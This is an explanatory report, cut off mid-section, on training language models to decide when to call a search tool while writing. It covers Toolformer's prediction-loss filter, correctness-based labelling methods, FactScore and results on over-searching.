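# How language models can learn, without human labels, when to search while writing

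## What a model decides when it searches in the middle of a text

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and draws most of its facts from its parameters, the numbers set during training. These facts have gaps and go out of date once training ends. Developers therefore often let a model make a search call, which means pausing in the middle of a text to query a search engine, database or question-answering system, then continuing with the result in view. A model that searches too rarely writes errors, but searching too often wastes time and money and occasionally leads it to replace a correct statement with something wrong it has just retrieved. Several research groups have tried to teach models when to search without paying people to mark the right places, and they disagree about what should replace those marks.

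For a short factual question, one search at the start is often enough. Long texts are harder, as *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a summary about Joe Biden. A search for his name before the first sentence may return nothing on his education or the date he announced his campaign, and the need for those facts becomes clear only when the text reaches them. The discussion below uses the example of a biography that has just reached the words "Joe Biden was born in".

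### Next-token prediction and prediction loss

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats.

Prediction loss measures how well the model does on text that already exists. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and over a longer stretch the losses add up. Suppose the biography continues "Scranton, Pennsylvania", and suppose the model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented, and the comma is left out):

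| Next word | Probability without a search | Loss | Probability with the search result in view | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.66 | | 0.27 |

The difference, 1.39, is how much the search reduces the loss. The whole reduction comes from predicting the town, because the state is easy to predict once "Scranton" appears in the text.

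We can compute this number only when we have the text that follows, so it is available for an existing web page but not for a page the model is still writing. The loss also measures agreement with the page rather than truth. If the page had said Biden was born in Philadelphia, a search that returned "Scranton" would probably have made the loss worse.

### How a search call works

The mechanics need little beyond next-token prediction and a program that watches the output. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, reserve a few strings as markers. At "Joe Biden was born in" the model can produce, in place of a town, the marker that opens a call. It then writes the name of a tool, a question and an arrow. When the arrow appears, the surrounding program interrupts decoding (the token-by-token writing), sends the question to the tool, pastes in the answer with a closing marker,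 and lets the model resume. With round brackets standing in for the markers, the line now reads:

> Joe Biden was born in (question: Where was Joe Biden born? → Scranton) Scranton, Pennsylvania.

The model assigns a probability to the marker that opens a search call, as it does to any other token. Training can therefore make the model more or less likely to search at a given point, just as it teaches the model which word comes next.

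Other systems vary the scheme. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model search repeatedly until it writes a final answer or uses up a fixed number of actions. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) has the model query a database with an entity and a relation, here "Joe Biden" and something like "birthplace". The database returns a single value instead of a passage. Jiang and colleagues' main method uses no markers. An outside program has the model draft the next sentence, checks the token probabilities and runs the search itself if one of them is too low.

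### When to search, what to ask, how to use the answer

When a model searches in the middle of a text, the model or the program around it has to decide when to search, how to word the query, and how to use the result. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for search, divides the task more finely, into six capabilities. This report is about deciding when to search.

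Whether a moment is a good one for a search depends partly on how well the model writes queries and reads the results. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he attended the University of Delaware. The model should search at that point, but a query made from the faulty draft may well return misleading pages. Even when the query is good, the model can fail to use what it finds. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies from PerplexityAI, a commercial system with a built-in search engine, against Wikipedia, which supported only 71.5% of the claims. The system could have scored 100% by copying the right page. A rule for when to search that suits one model and search engine may therefore not suit another.

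### What a search is worth

The natural measure is a comparison:

*value of a search = quality of the text with it − quality of the text without it − cost of the search*

*CoBRA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs the same question once with search and once without, and defines the value of searching as the first score minus the second. Each score is the answer's correctness minus a weighted penalty for tool use. In the paper's evaluation, a correct answer counts 1 and each call subtracts 0.1. A single search is therefore worth 0.9 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −0.1 if it changes nothing, and −1.1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

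Searching makes good answers worse often enough to matter. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked models to describe 500 entities from real chat logs, once without web search and once with a required search, and had a language model grade the descriptions for factual accuracy. Of the descriptions that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote without search, 350 scored low or middling, and searching raised 154 of these to a higher band. It also lowered 48 of the 150 that were already good.

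Wu and colleagues then worked out what a perfect chooser would have achieved, one that searched only where search had in fact helped:

| Policy | GPT-OSS-120B: score (share of cases searched) | GPT-5.5: score (share of cases searched) |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.61 (0%) | 0.85 (0%) |
| Always search | 0.76 (100%) | 0.86 (100%) |
| Model decides | 0.72 (30%) | 0.85 (32%) |
| Perfect hindsight | 0.81 (61%) | 0.94 (39%) |

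Searching every time raises GPT-5.5's score by one point out of 100, while choosing perfectly when to search raises it by nine. This fits a proposition in *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) that choosing when to search can add much only if search both rescues and harms many answers. If harm is rare, a system may as well always search, and if rescues are rare, it may as well never search. The nine-point gain is probably an overestimate, because GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling. Its score on an entity would vary somewhat between runs even if search did nothing, so a policy that takes the better of two noisy scores gains points from that variation alone. Wu and colleagues' human check of the grading also covered only 100 samples.

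Wasteful searching is usually called over-searching, which *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines as calling the search tool when doing so does not improve the response. Besides the wasted time and money, the paper reports that search makes models worse at declining to answer questions that have no answer, although it generally raises accuracy on questions that do.

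A model that has reached "was born in" cannot observe the value of a search, because that would mean comparing a continuation written with the search to one written without it, and the model is writing only one. It also has no correct biography to grade either continuation against. It must choose before the result arrives, which is why *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) separates the expected information gain of a query, which can guide the choice, from the gain that a particular result brings, which can be negative. The value of a search changes with the state of the draft. A page that gives Biden's birthplace is very useful at "was born in" but almost useless a paragraph later, and *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes this dependence on the draft in its definition of utility.

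Developers can get closer to the comparison during training, because they can run both branches and often have a reference text or an answer key. But the finished model has to act on something it can compute before the search, so every method relies on a stand-in for the value. Wu and colleagues distinguish two things a stand-in might track. Need is whether the model would fail unaided, and it depends only on the model and the task. Utility is whether the search would help, and it also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. In their experiments, need was much easier to predict than utility. Huang and colleagues still list learning to anticipate the value of unseen evidence as an open problem.

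### Where the training signal comes from

Three kinds of training recur in this field, and the source of the signal tells them apart.

In self-supervised learning, the text itself supplies the signal. Because the biography continues with "Scranton", that is the right prediction, and nobody has to label it. In supervised learning, the signal is a label from outside the text, such as "search" or "do not search" at a given point. A person or a stronger model can write the label. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) got its labels by prompting GPT-4. In reinforcement learning, the model acts first and then receives a score, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. Jin and colleagues, for example, reward the model when its final answer matches the reference answer, and leave it to learn which searches lead to a match.

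Some methods combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues use their with-and-without comparison first to select the supervised examples and then as part of the reinforcement-learning signal. "Without human labels" means only that no person marks where a search belongs. People still wrote the handful of demonstrations that Toolformer starts from and the answer keys behind most of the rewards.

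All three kinds of training share a problem: when a search result sits in the middle of a training text, ordinary training would teach the model to produce that result itself. Loss masking prevents this by leaving the retrieved tokens out of the loss. In the line about Biden, the training program would skip the "Scranton" that the tool returned and count the "Scranton" that the model wrote next. *Self-RAG* and *Search-R1* both mask retrieved tokens. *R1-Searcher* (2025) explains that the model is not meant to generate the retrieved documents, and Jin and colleagues add that masking keeps reinforcement learning stable. Zhao and colleagues mask looked-up values throughout pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, to discourage the model from memorising those facts at all.

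### FactScore

To find out whether searching improved a long text, researchers need a grade finer than "right" or "wrong". FactScore, from Min and colleagues, is a common choice. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a reference source:

*FactScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the text*

The sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania, in 1944" contains a town, a state and a year. The year should be 1942, so the sentence scores two out of three, or 67%. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answered.

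Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5% for accuracy and ChatGPT 58.3%. These scores are out of date, since the systems are from early 2023, but the differences between types of facts are relevant to deciding when to search. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. For every system, facts late in a biography were less accurate than early ones. Min and colleagues thought this was likely because texts mention the early facts more often and because early errors lead to later ones.

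The measure counts precision and ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining the hard cases. A method that makes a model terser can therefore seem to make it better informed. The measure also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score no more than a wrong film credit.

### Five views and the questions between them

The main proposals each use a different proxy for the value of a search, so a search after "Joe Biden was born in" would be evaluated differently under each.

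- Prediction loss should decide. The training procedure tries a search at this point and keeps it as an example if the result makes the words that really follow, "Scranton, Pennsylvania", sufficiently easier to predict.
- Labels should come from right answers or a stronger judge. Developers test whether the model can name Biden's birthplace with and without a search, or they ask a model such as GPT-4 whether a search would help.
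- The model's own confidence is enough. A rule looks at the probability of the town in the model's draft and starts a search if that probability is low.
- Pretraining should fix which facts the model looks up. A birthplace is specific to one person and of no use for any other sentence, so it belongs in the database, and the model learns to look it up whether or not it could have recalled it.
- Reward for the final answer should teach searching. Nothing at this point counts by itself; the model makes many complete attempts, some with a search here and some without, and training favours whatever the successful ones did.

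The first disagreement is over whether a fall in prediction loss shows that a search was needed. A search result can make the next words more predictable by supplying a missing fact or by hinting at the wording the page happens to use. Only in the first case did the model have a knowledge gap, a fact it would have got wrong from memory.

Searching at the right moment depends on whether a model can notice a missing fact before writing it. Jiang and colleagues build on the observation that a model often assigns low probability to its words when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Zou and colleagues object that a confident model can still be wrong, especially about rare facts and facts that have changed. If such errors are frequent, a model that searches only when its confidence is low will miss many of the places where a search would help most.

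The last dispute is about what reinforcement learning adds. A reward for the finished answer reflects what users want better than prediction loss does. But the model gets only one reward per attempt, and an attempt may contain several searches. Zou and colleagues argue that this reward does not separate out what each search contributed and may even encourage the model to search too often.

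## The view that prediction loss should decide

The first of the five views is that a model should learn from searches that make the text after them much easier to predict. Schick and colleagues first stated this view in full in 2023 with Toolformer, a model built mainly at Meta. They wanted to avoid human labels partly because of the cost, and partly because the searches people find useful may not be the ones that help a model.

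### A forerunner that needed an answer key

A year earlier, in *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) had let a model collect its own examples of tool use. They used T5, a family of Google language models, and Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries with short answers. The model began with 150 demonstrations of a search. It then wrote queries for the training questions, read the results and answered, making up to 600 attempts per question. A program kept the attempts whose answers matched the reference closely enough and added them to the collection for the next round of training. After two rounds, a version with 220 million parameters outscored a plain T5 with 3 billion. The retrieval was easy, though, because the index held only the Wikipedia passages that came with the questions and contained their answers.

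This procedure works only where somebody has written down the right answer. Every example in the collection also contains a search, so the model learns what to search for but not when a search is needed. Schick and colleagues removed both restrictions in Toolformer by using the next few words of an ordinary web page instead of a written answer. Parisi and colleagues describe their loop as a special case of reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, and the Toolformer procedure can be read similarly.

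### Proposing and running the searches

For each tool, Schick and colleagues wrote a prompt with an instruction and a few example passages into which they had inserted calls to the tool by hand. The sentence about Joe Biden's birthplace comes from one of these prompts. Below the examples, they put a new passage of plain web text for the model to copy out with calls added.

The program then computes the probability that the model would start a call at each position in the passage. It keeps the five most probable positions, or fewer if fewer than five have a probability above 5%. The model writes up to five different calls at each of these positions, and the program sends them all to the tool and stores the results.

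Two of Toolformer's five tools retrieve facts. One is Atlas, a question-answering language model with access to retrieved documents. The other is a keyword search engine that returns short snippets from Wikipedia. The remaining three tools are a calculator, a calendar and a translation system.

When the model proposes its questions, the prompt contains the whole passage, including the answer. At "Pittsburgh is also known as", the model can ask for the city's other name because it has read that "the Steel City" comes next. A model writing a new text cannot read ahead in this way. Schick and colleagues addressed this problem for translation by removing calls to translate a phrase that appears only later in the passage. They describe no equivalent check for questions and search terms, which would be harder to devise.

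### The loss filter

Most of the proposed calls are useless, and the loss filter is there to remove them. It compares how well the model predicts the coming tokens with and without the result. For a call at a given position, let *p₀* be the probability of the next token in the passage, *p₁* that of the token after it, and so on. The weighted prediction loss, with natural logarithms, is

*L(prefix) = −(w₀ log p₀ + w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)*

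The prefix is whatever text the model reads before the passage, and each probability also takes into account the earlier tokens in the passage. The weights for the first five tokens are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, which fall in equal steps and add up to 1. All later tokens have a weight of zero.

The filter computes this loss under three conditions and combines them as follows:

*loss with the result = L(call and result)*

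*loss without the result = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)*

*keep the call if loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold*

The comparison includes the call without its result because the question alone can reveal part of the answer. In their conference slides, Schick and colleagues illustrate this with unweighted losses for the Pittsburgh sentence. The loss on "the Steel City" is 2.5 with no call, 2.1 when the model sees only the question about Pittsburgh's other name, and 0.8 when it also sees the answer. The call therefore scores 1.3 rather than 1.7, because the question alone accounts for the other 0.4. A question about which country Pittsburgh is in, the published paper's example of a rejected call, returns "United States" and raises the loss.

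When computing these losses, Schick and colleagues place the call and its result before the whole passage, although the finished training example will have them in the middle. GPT-J, the model they fine-tuned, had not yet been trained on text with tool calls, so interrupting a sentence with a bracketed question would have made the following words harder to predict, however useful the answer. The score therefore estimates how much the information helps under conditions slightly different from those in which the trained model will use it.

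### A worked example

Consider "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania" again, still with invented probabilities and without the comma. This time a weak model gives "Scranton" a probability of only 0.02, and the search returns "Scranton, Pennsylvania". Suppose also that the question alone does not help, so the comparison is with making no call.

| Token | Weight | Probability without the result | Probability with the result | Weighted loss reduction |
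|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Pennsylvania | 4/15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Next three tokens | 1/5, 2/15, 1/15 | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.43 |

The call passes a threshold of 1.0 but fails one of 2.0. The model in the earlier illustration, which gave "Scranton" a probability of 0.20 without the result and 0.80 with it, would score only 0.46 under these weights. At a threshold of 1.0, the filter would keep the search for the weak model and drop it for the better one, which is desirable because the rule should depend on what each model can already predict.

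The rule is also demanding. If the search result changes the probability of only the first token, a loss reduction of 1.0 requires that probability to rise about twentyfold, so the model must initially have given the true token less than 5%. A threshold of 2.0 requires a rise of about 400 times. The filter therefore selects places where the model gave the true text a very low probability and passes over many where it was only moderately uncertain.

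The call's position also affects the total. If the same call came three words earlier, before "was born in", the town would be the fourth token and have a weight of 2/15. The total would fall to about 0.55, below a threshold of 1.0. Schick and colleagues chose the weights so that the model would learn to make a call close to where it needs the information. This is a drawback for long texts, because the filter measures a search's benefit over only the next five tokens. A page about Biden's early life might supply facts for a whole paragraph, but any benefit after the first few words would not count.

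### From surviving calls to a trained model

Schick and colleagues applied the procedure to part of CCNet, a large collection of web pages, using GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. The number of training examples that survived depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Question answering | Wikipedia search | Calculator | Calendar | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51,987 | 207,241 | 3,680 | 61,811 | 3,156 |
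| 1.0 | 18,526 | 60,974 | 994 | 20,587 | 1,034 |
| 2.0 | 5,135 | 13,944 | 138 | 3,007 | 229 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 removes over 90% of the examples for every tool. To obtain enough data, Schick and colleagues used 1.0 as the standard value and 0.5 for the calculator and the translation system, which would otherwise have had too few examples. Their main experiments do not compare models trained at different thresholds. They also do not include a model trained on unfiltered calls, which would have tested the filter's contribution most directly.

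In a sample of calls scored by how much they reduced prediction loss, high scores mostly went to sensible calls. The highest, 5.49, went to a Wikipedia search about an old war memorial. The result named Sir Richard Assheton, and the page continued with the same name. A question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08. The lowest score, −1.23, went to the garbled question "Who was last time I was with?", whose answer made the following words harder to predict. But a search that returned an irrelevant pop song still scored 0.92, so a fall in loss does not always mean that the model was missing a fact.

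The program then inserts the surviving calls and their results into the passages at the chosen positions. The developers fine-tune GPT-J (train it further) on the new text, using at most 25,000 examples per tool. The passages are otherwise unchanged, so the model keeps learning from ordinary web text while it learns when to start a call.

The training data is a less reliable guide to when not to search. The developers discarded every passage in which no call survived, so the model saw no examples of passages that needed no tool. In the remaining passages, every position without a call teaches the model to keep writing, including many where the program never tried a search, some of which would have been good places for one.

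The fine-tuning used the standard objective, and the paper mentions no loss masking. If the tool results were part of the loss, GPT-J was also learning to produce them from memory. The arithmetic tests show some sign of this, as Toolformer did better than GPT-J even with its tools switched off. On ASDiv, a set of word problems, it scored 14.8 without tools, against 7.5 for GPT-J. Schick and colleagues suspect that it had learned from the many worked calls in its training data. With the calculator available, it scored 40.4.

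When the trained model writes, it makes calls in the way described earlier, and the filter plays no part.

### Results on factual questions

Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer on short factual tasks, with instructions but no worked examples. In LAMA, a benchmark of short statements that are each missing a fact, an answer counted as correct if the right word was among the first five the model wrote. For the three question-answering sets, the answer had to appear within the first twenty words.

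The comparison included GPT-J as released, GPT-J fine-tuned on the same web text without tool calls, and Toolformer with its tools disabled. OPT and GPT-3 were much larger and had no tools. All scores are percentages.

| Model | LAMA: SQuAD | LAMA: Google-RE | LAMA: T-REx | Web Questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6.7 billion) | 17.8 | 4.9 | 31.9 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
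| GPT-J, same text without calls | 19.2 | 5.6 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 45.6 |
| Toolformer, tools disabled | 22.1 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 18.9 | 12.6 | 46.7 |
| Toolformer | 33.8 | 11.5 | 53.5 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 48.8 |
| OPT (66 billion) | 21.6 | 2.9 | 30.1 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 26.8 | 7.0 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 22.6 | 65.9 |

On LAMA, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model some 25 times its size, mostly by querying Atlas. The developers had blocked Wikipedia search for this test because LAMA takes its statements from Wikipedia. For the question-answering sets they blocked Atlas instead, because it would have made the task trivial, so Toolformer had to rely on Wikipedia search. Its gains were smaller there, and GPT-3 did better. Schick and colleagues attribute this to the crude search engine and the fact that Toolformer could not rephrase a query that had failed.

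These results date from early 2023 and come from a base model that was already weak at the time. At least one of them did not hold for a better model. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Schick and colleagues repeated the procedure with LLaMA 7B, a stronger model of about the same size, and the benefit of the Wikipedia search tool disappeared. A keyword search that helps a model with poor recall may add little for one that can already answer most of the questions. They also found that having the stronger model propose and score its own calls worked better than fine-tuning it on existing data. This supports the idea that which searches are useful depends on the model.

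Schick and colleagues also trained four smaller models from the GPT-2 family, with between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Models began to benefit from tools at around 775 million parameters. Below that size, they scored about the same with tools as without, except that Wikipedia search helped even small models somewhat.

Fine-tuning on calls did no measurable harm to ordinary writing, as judged by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token (lower is better). With its tools disabled, Toolformer had a perplexity of 10.3 on Wikipedia text and 10.5 on unseen web pages, the same as the GPT-J model fine-tuned without calls. Schick and colleagues did not measure perplexity with the tools enabled, because they would have had to sum over every call the model might make at every position. So although the method rests on the claim that searches lower prediction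 loss, they did not measure whether the finished model's own searches lowered it on new text.

### How often Toolformer searched

The scores above depend on a setting that affects when the model searches. These tests ordinarily use greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next token, so Toolformer would search only where the token that opens a call was the most probable. Schick and colleagues relaxed this rule and started a call whenever that token was among the *k* most probable, with *k* set to 10. Decoding is greedy when *k* = 1, and the model never searches when *k* = 0.

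The paper reports how scores on T-REx and Web Questions change with *k*. "With call" is the score on the items where the model searched, and "no call" is the score on the rest.

| *k* | T-REx: share searched | With call | No call | All items | Web Questions: share searched | With call | No call | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | – | 34.9 | 34.9 | 0.0% | – | 18.9 | 18.9 |
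| 1 | 40.3% | 53.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 | 8.5% | 17.1 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 58.0 | 29.0 | 52.9 | 99.3% | 26.5 | 6.6 | 26.3 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 54.0 | 22.5 | 53.5 | 100.0% | 26.4 | – | 26.3 |

At *k* = 10, the setting used for the published scores, Toolformer searched on 98.1% of the T-REx items and on every item in Web Questions. A program that always ran one search per question would have done about as well. The gains are therefore evidence that GPT-J can write a usable query and read the result, but not that its learned timing is useful.

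The greedy row is more informative. With greedy decoding, Toolformer searched on 40.3% of the T-REx items and tended not to search on those it could answer without help. It scored 44.3 on the items it did not search, compared with 34.9 on the whole set without tools. Without searching, it would therefore have got only about 21% of the other items right, and searching raised this to 53%. Toolformer's overall score was 47.8, whereas by a rough calculation the same number of searches on randomly chosen items would have brought it to about 42 or 43. GPT-J had apparently learned something about the gaps in its knowledge from the loss-filtered training data.

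It had not taught it to search often enough. The searches that Toolformer skipped under greedy decoding were still worth making, since the score rose by almost another six points when it made nearly all of them. On Web Questions the shortfall was much worse. Greedy decoding led to a search on only 8.5% of the questions, and the score rose by 0.4 points, no more than one would expect from randomly placed searches. (The figures in that row do not quite add up, so finer comparisons are not safe.)

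Raising *k* made Toolformer search often enough, but less selectively. At *k* = 3, it did badly on the T-REx items it left unsearched, scoring 29.0, and at *k* = 10 this score fell to 22.5. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration seen under greedy decoding is lost at higher values of *k*.

None of these tests penalizes searching, and almost every item calls for a specific fact, so constant searching was bound to score well. Most positions in a long text, however, need no search. Toolformer's training data resemble this case, with calls scattered through web pages, but its tests consist of short completions.

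### What the method leaves out

Schick and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that Toolformer cannot use the result of one tool call as input to another. The program generated the calls for each tool independently, so the training data contain no such chains. This limit shows in one of their tests, where the best way to complete "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is to get the date from the calendar and then look up who Ronaldo plays for at that date. Toolformer used the calendar on 0.2% of such items.

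The model could not have completed the chain anyway, because the developers allowed only one call per input. They feared that without this limit it might call tools in a loop and never produce any text. One call is clearly too few for a biography that needs a dozen facts, and the experiments don't show how the model would behave with more. The model also cannot browse through several results or refine a query.

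Whether Toolformer makes a call often depends on the exact wording of the input. This is awkward because the decision is supposed to reflect what the model knows, and a rephrased question needs the same fact. The method is also inefficient for some tools. Processing more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

Finally, the decision to search doesn't take into account how much time or computation the search uses. Training could account for this crudely by requiring a larger loss reduction for tools that use more. Schick and colleagues did set thresholds tool by tool, but they based them on how many examples they needed.

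An alternative that needs no training is to show a model a few examples of inline calls in its prompt. Jacovi (2024), in *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, reports more than 340 experiments on prompted tool use at Google Research, including the inline format that Toolformer uses. In almost all settings the models did no better with tools than without, even on questions about rare entities, where a search ought to help most. The models, which included GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM, are now old but were larger and more capable than GPT-J. Jacovi concludes that training models to use tools is more promising, which supports Toolformer's general approach. However, on tasks that needed retrieved knowledge, models did measurably better when they finished an answer first and then used the tool to correct it, which counts against searching in the middle of a text.

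### Later uses of the idea

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Toolformer as the starting point for training data that models generate themselves, and restates its criterion as the reduction in prediction loss after the tool's response. The large datasets that followed mostly used a different method. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes them as relying on synthesis, in which programs and models produce artificial tools, dialogues and solution paths on a large scale. Two of them, ToolACE and APIGen, keep an example if it passes checks on its format, execution and meaning. A call can pass all of these checks even if the model would have written the same correct answer without it.

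How developers filter such data still affects when a model uses its tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* examines refusal-like turns in public datasets. A small model learned not to call tools when these turns were filtered one way, and not to decline requests when they were filtered another way.

The visual-tool project *OpenVisTool* (2026) is closer to the loss filter. It keeps a recorded sequence of tool calls for training if the results help a separate "probe" model, and compares this rule with the more common one of keeping any sequence that ends in a correct answer. To test the trained models, the researchers showed their tool calls and the results to the probe, Qwen3.5-9B, but removed the reasoning and final answers so that the probe could not copy them. Calls from both trained models helped the probe, but those from the model trained on useful sequences consistently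 helped it more. Filtering for usefulness can thus teach a model to gather better evidence than filtering for correct answers alone. The test somewhat favours the usefulness filter, since it measures the same quality that the filter selected for. The tools also process images rather than search for facts.

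## The view that labels should come from right answers or a stronger judge

Toolformer's loss filter keeps a search if the result helps the model predict the next few tokens of a web page, but users mostly care whether the answer is right. On this view, developers should take questions with known answers, run the model with and without search, and train it to search on the ones it got right only with search.

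Such labels directly train the decision to search. *AdaSearch* (2025) argues that earlier search agents have no explicit supervision for this decision, and that counting their search calls does not distinguish necessary calls from unnecessary ones. A correctness label makes that distinction for each question. It also identifies searches that make an answer worse. In an example from *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), InstructGPT correctly answered that German Shepherds often work as guide dogs, then changed to a wrong answer after reading relevant but unhelpful passages.

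Biographies and other long texts have no single right answer to check, so in a variant of this view, the labels come from a stronger model that judges where a search would help. Self-RAG is the best-known example.

### From outcomes to labels

Four methods turn right and wrong answers into labels. *When to Retrieve* (Labruna, Campos and Azkune, 2024) asks the model each question without search and gives the label "search" to every question the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues run the model with and without retrieved passages and compare the scores. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) adds a third run in which the model can search several times, and labels each question with the simplest strategy that gets it right. *When Should LLMs Search?* (Kim, 2026) compares a run without search to one in which the model must search.

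| Outcome | Labruna and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | Do not search | Do not search | No search | No search |
| Right only with search | Search | Search | One search or several | Search |
| Wrong either way | Search | Discard the question | Guess from the dataset | Unsolved |

The methods differ only on questions that the model gets wrong with or without search. Labruna and colleagues label these for search too, because their labels record only that the model failed without it. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the labels measure need but not utility. Jeong and colleagues guess the label for these questions from the dataset they come from. They label a question "one search" if each question in its dataset rests on one document, and "several" if the dataset was built to require several documents.

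### Three early methods and their scores

Labruna and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using questions from either Natural Questions (58,880 questions) or SQuAD (87,599). They turned each question the model had answered wrongly into two training examples. The first teaches the model to respond to the question with a special token that requests a search. The second teaches it to give the right answer when the question comes with the dataset's own supporting passage. They tested the model on PopQA, which has 14,282 questions about subjects from famous to obscure.

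| Training questions | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Share searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.4% | 35.9% | 36.8% | 82% |
| SQuAD | 21.2% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 84% |

The gain over constant searching is small, but the model had learned something about what it didn't know. When the SQuAD-trained version asked for a search, its accuracy was 9.9% without one and 33.4% with one. When it chose to answer directly, it scored 62.9% from memory and would have scored 57.7% with a search. By a rough calculation, the same model would have reached about 37.3% by searching every time, and about 34.3% by skipping the same number of searches at random. So it chose well, but search usually helps on this test, so choosing could add little. The model was also wrong on more than a third of the questions it answered from memory. Labruna and colleagues found that the main bottleneck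 was the search system, since the model did much better when it received the right passage.

Wang and colleagues used the labels to decide when InstructGPT and ChatGPT should search, without changing either model. One method shows the model a few labelled questions in its prompt, another trains a small classifier, and a third finds the labelled questions most similar to the new one and follows their labels, adjusting for how common each label is. For instance, when asked whether *In a Roman Osteria* is a 19th-century work of art, the program finds three training questions about paintings. InstructGPT got all three wrong without search and right with it, so the program searches. As a baseline that needs no labels, they asked the model whether it needed more information.

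The scores below are averages over five question sets, with one of the sets counted on two measures.

| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Always search | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| Ask the model | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Trained classifier | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| Similar labelled questions | 68.2 | 70.6 |

Asking the model whether it could answer unaided did about as well as a fixed rule. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT was right on only 72–73% of those it said it could answer. Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to questions where searching changed whether the answer was right, so choosing at random would give the better choice half the time. Asking the model gave the better choice less than half the time on some datasets. The method based on similar questions gave it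 55–78% of the time, so at least 22% of its choices were still wrong.

Jeong and colleagues trained a separate classifier, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, to read the question and choose between no search, one search and several. Its outcome labels came from 400 questions in each of six datasets, three of which contain questions that require combining documents. In the table, F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and "searches" is the average number of search-and-answer steps per question.

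| Strategy | FLAN-T5-XL: F1 | Searches | GPT-3.5: F1 | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 21.1 | 0 | 48.6 | 0 |
| Always search once | 44.3 | 1 | 47.0 | 1 |
| Always use the several-search method | 48.9 | 4.69 | 50.9 | 2.81 |
| Classifier decides | 46.9 | 2.17 | 50.9 | 1.03 |
| Perfect classifier | 56.3 | 1.28 | 62.8 | 0.50 |

With GPT-3.5, the classifier matched the several-search method while searching little more than a third as often. A perfect classifier would have scored twelve points higher with about half as many searches. The real one picked the right label only 55% of the time and was worst at recognising questions that needed no search. It identified 31% of these and sent the rest to the search engine, probably because the wording of a question indicates a good deal about how many documents it requires but much less about whether a particular model can answer it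 unaided.

When Jeong and colleagues left out the guessed labels, the classifier's accuracy rose to 60% but the answers got worse. They suggest this happened because the classifier then had no examples of questions that no strategy had answered correctly. The next section discusses a comparison of 35 adaptive-retrieval methods, which tests trained classifiers of this kind against the model's own confidence.

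### The search-routing study of 2026

Kim's workshop paper from July 2026 applies the same idea to two small recent models, Gemma E2B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each model answers every question three times, first with search disabled, then with search required, and then with search optional. A judge marks each run as a success or failure. The first two runs set the target for whether to search, and the third shows how far the model's own choice departs from it.

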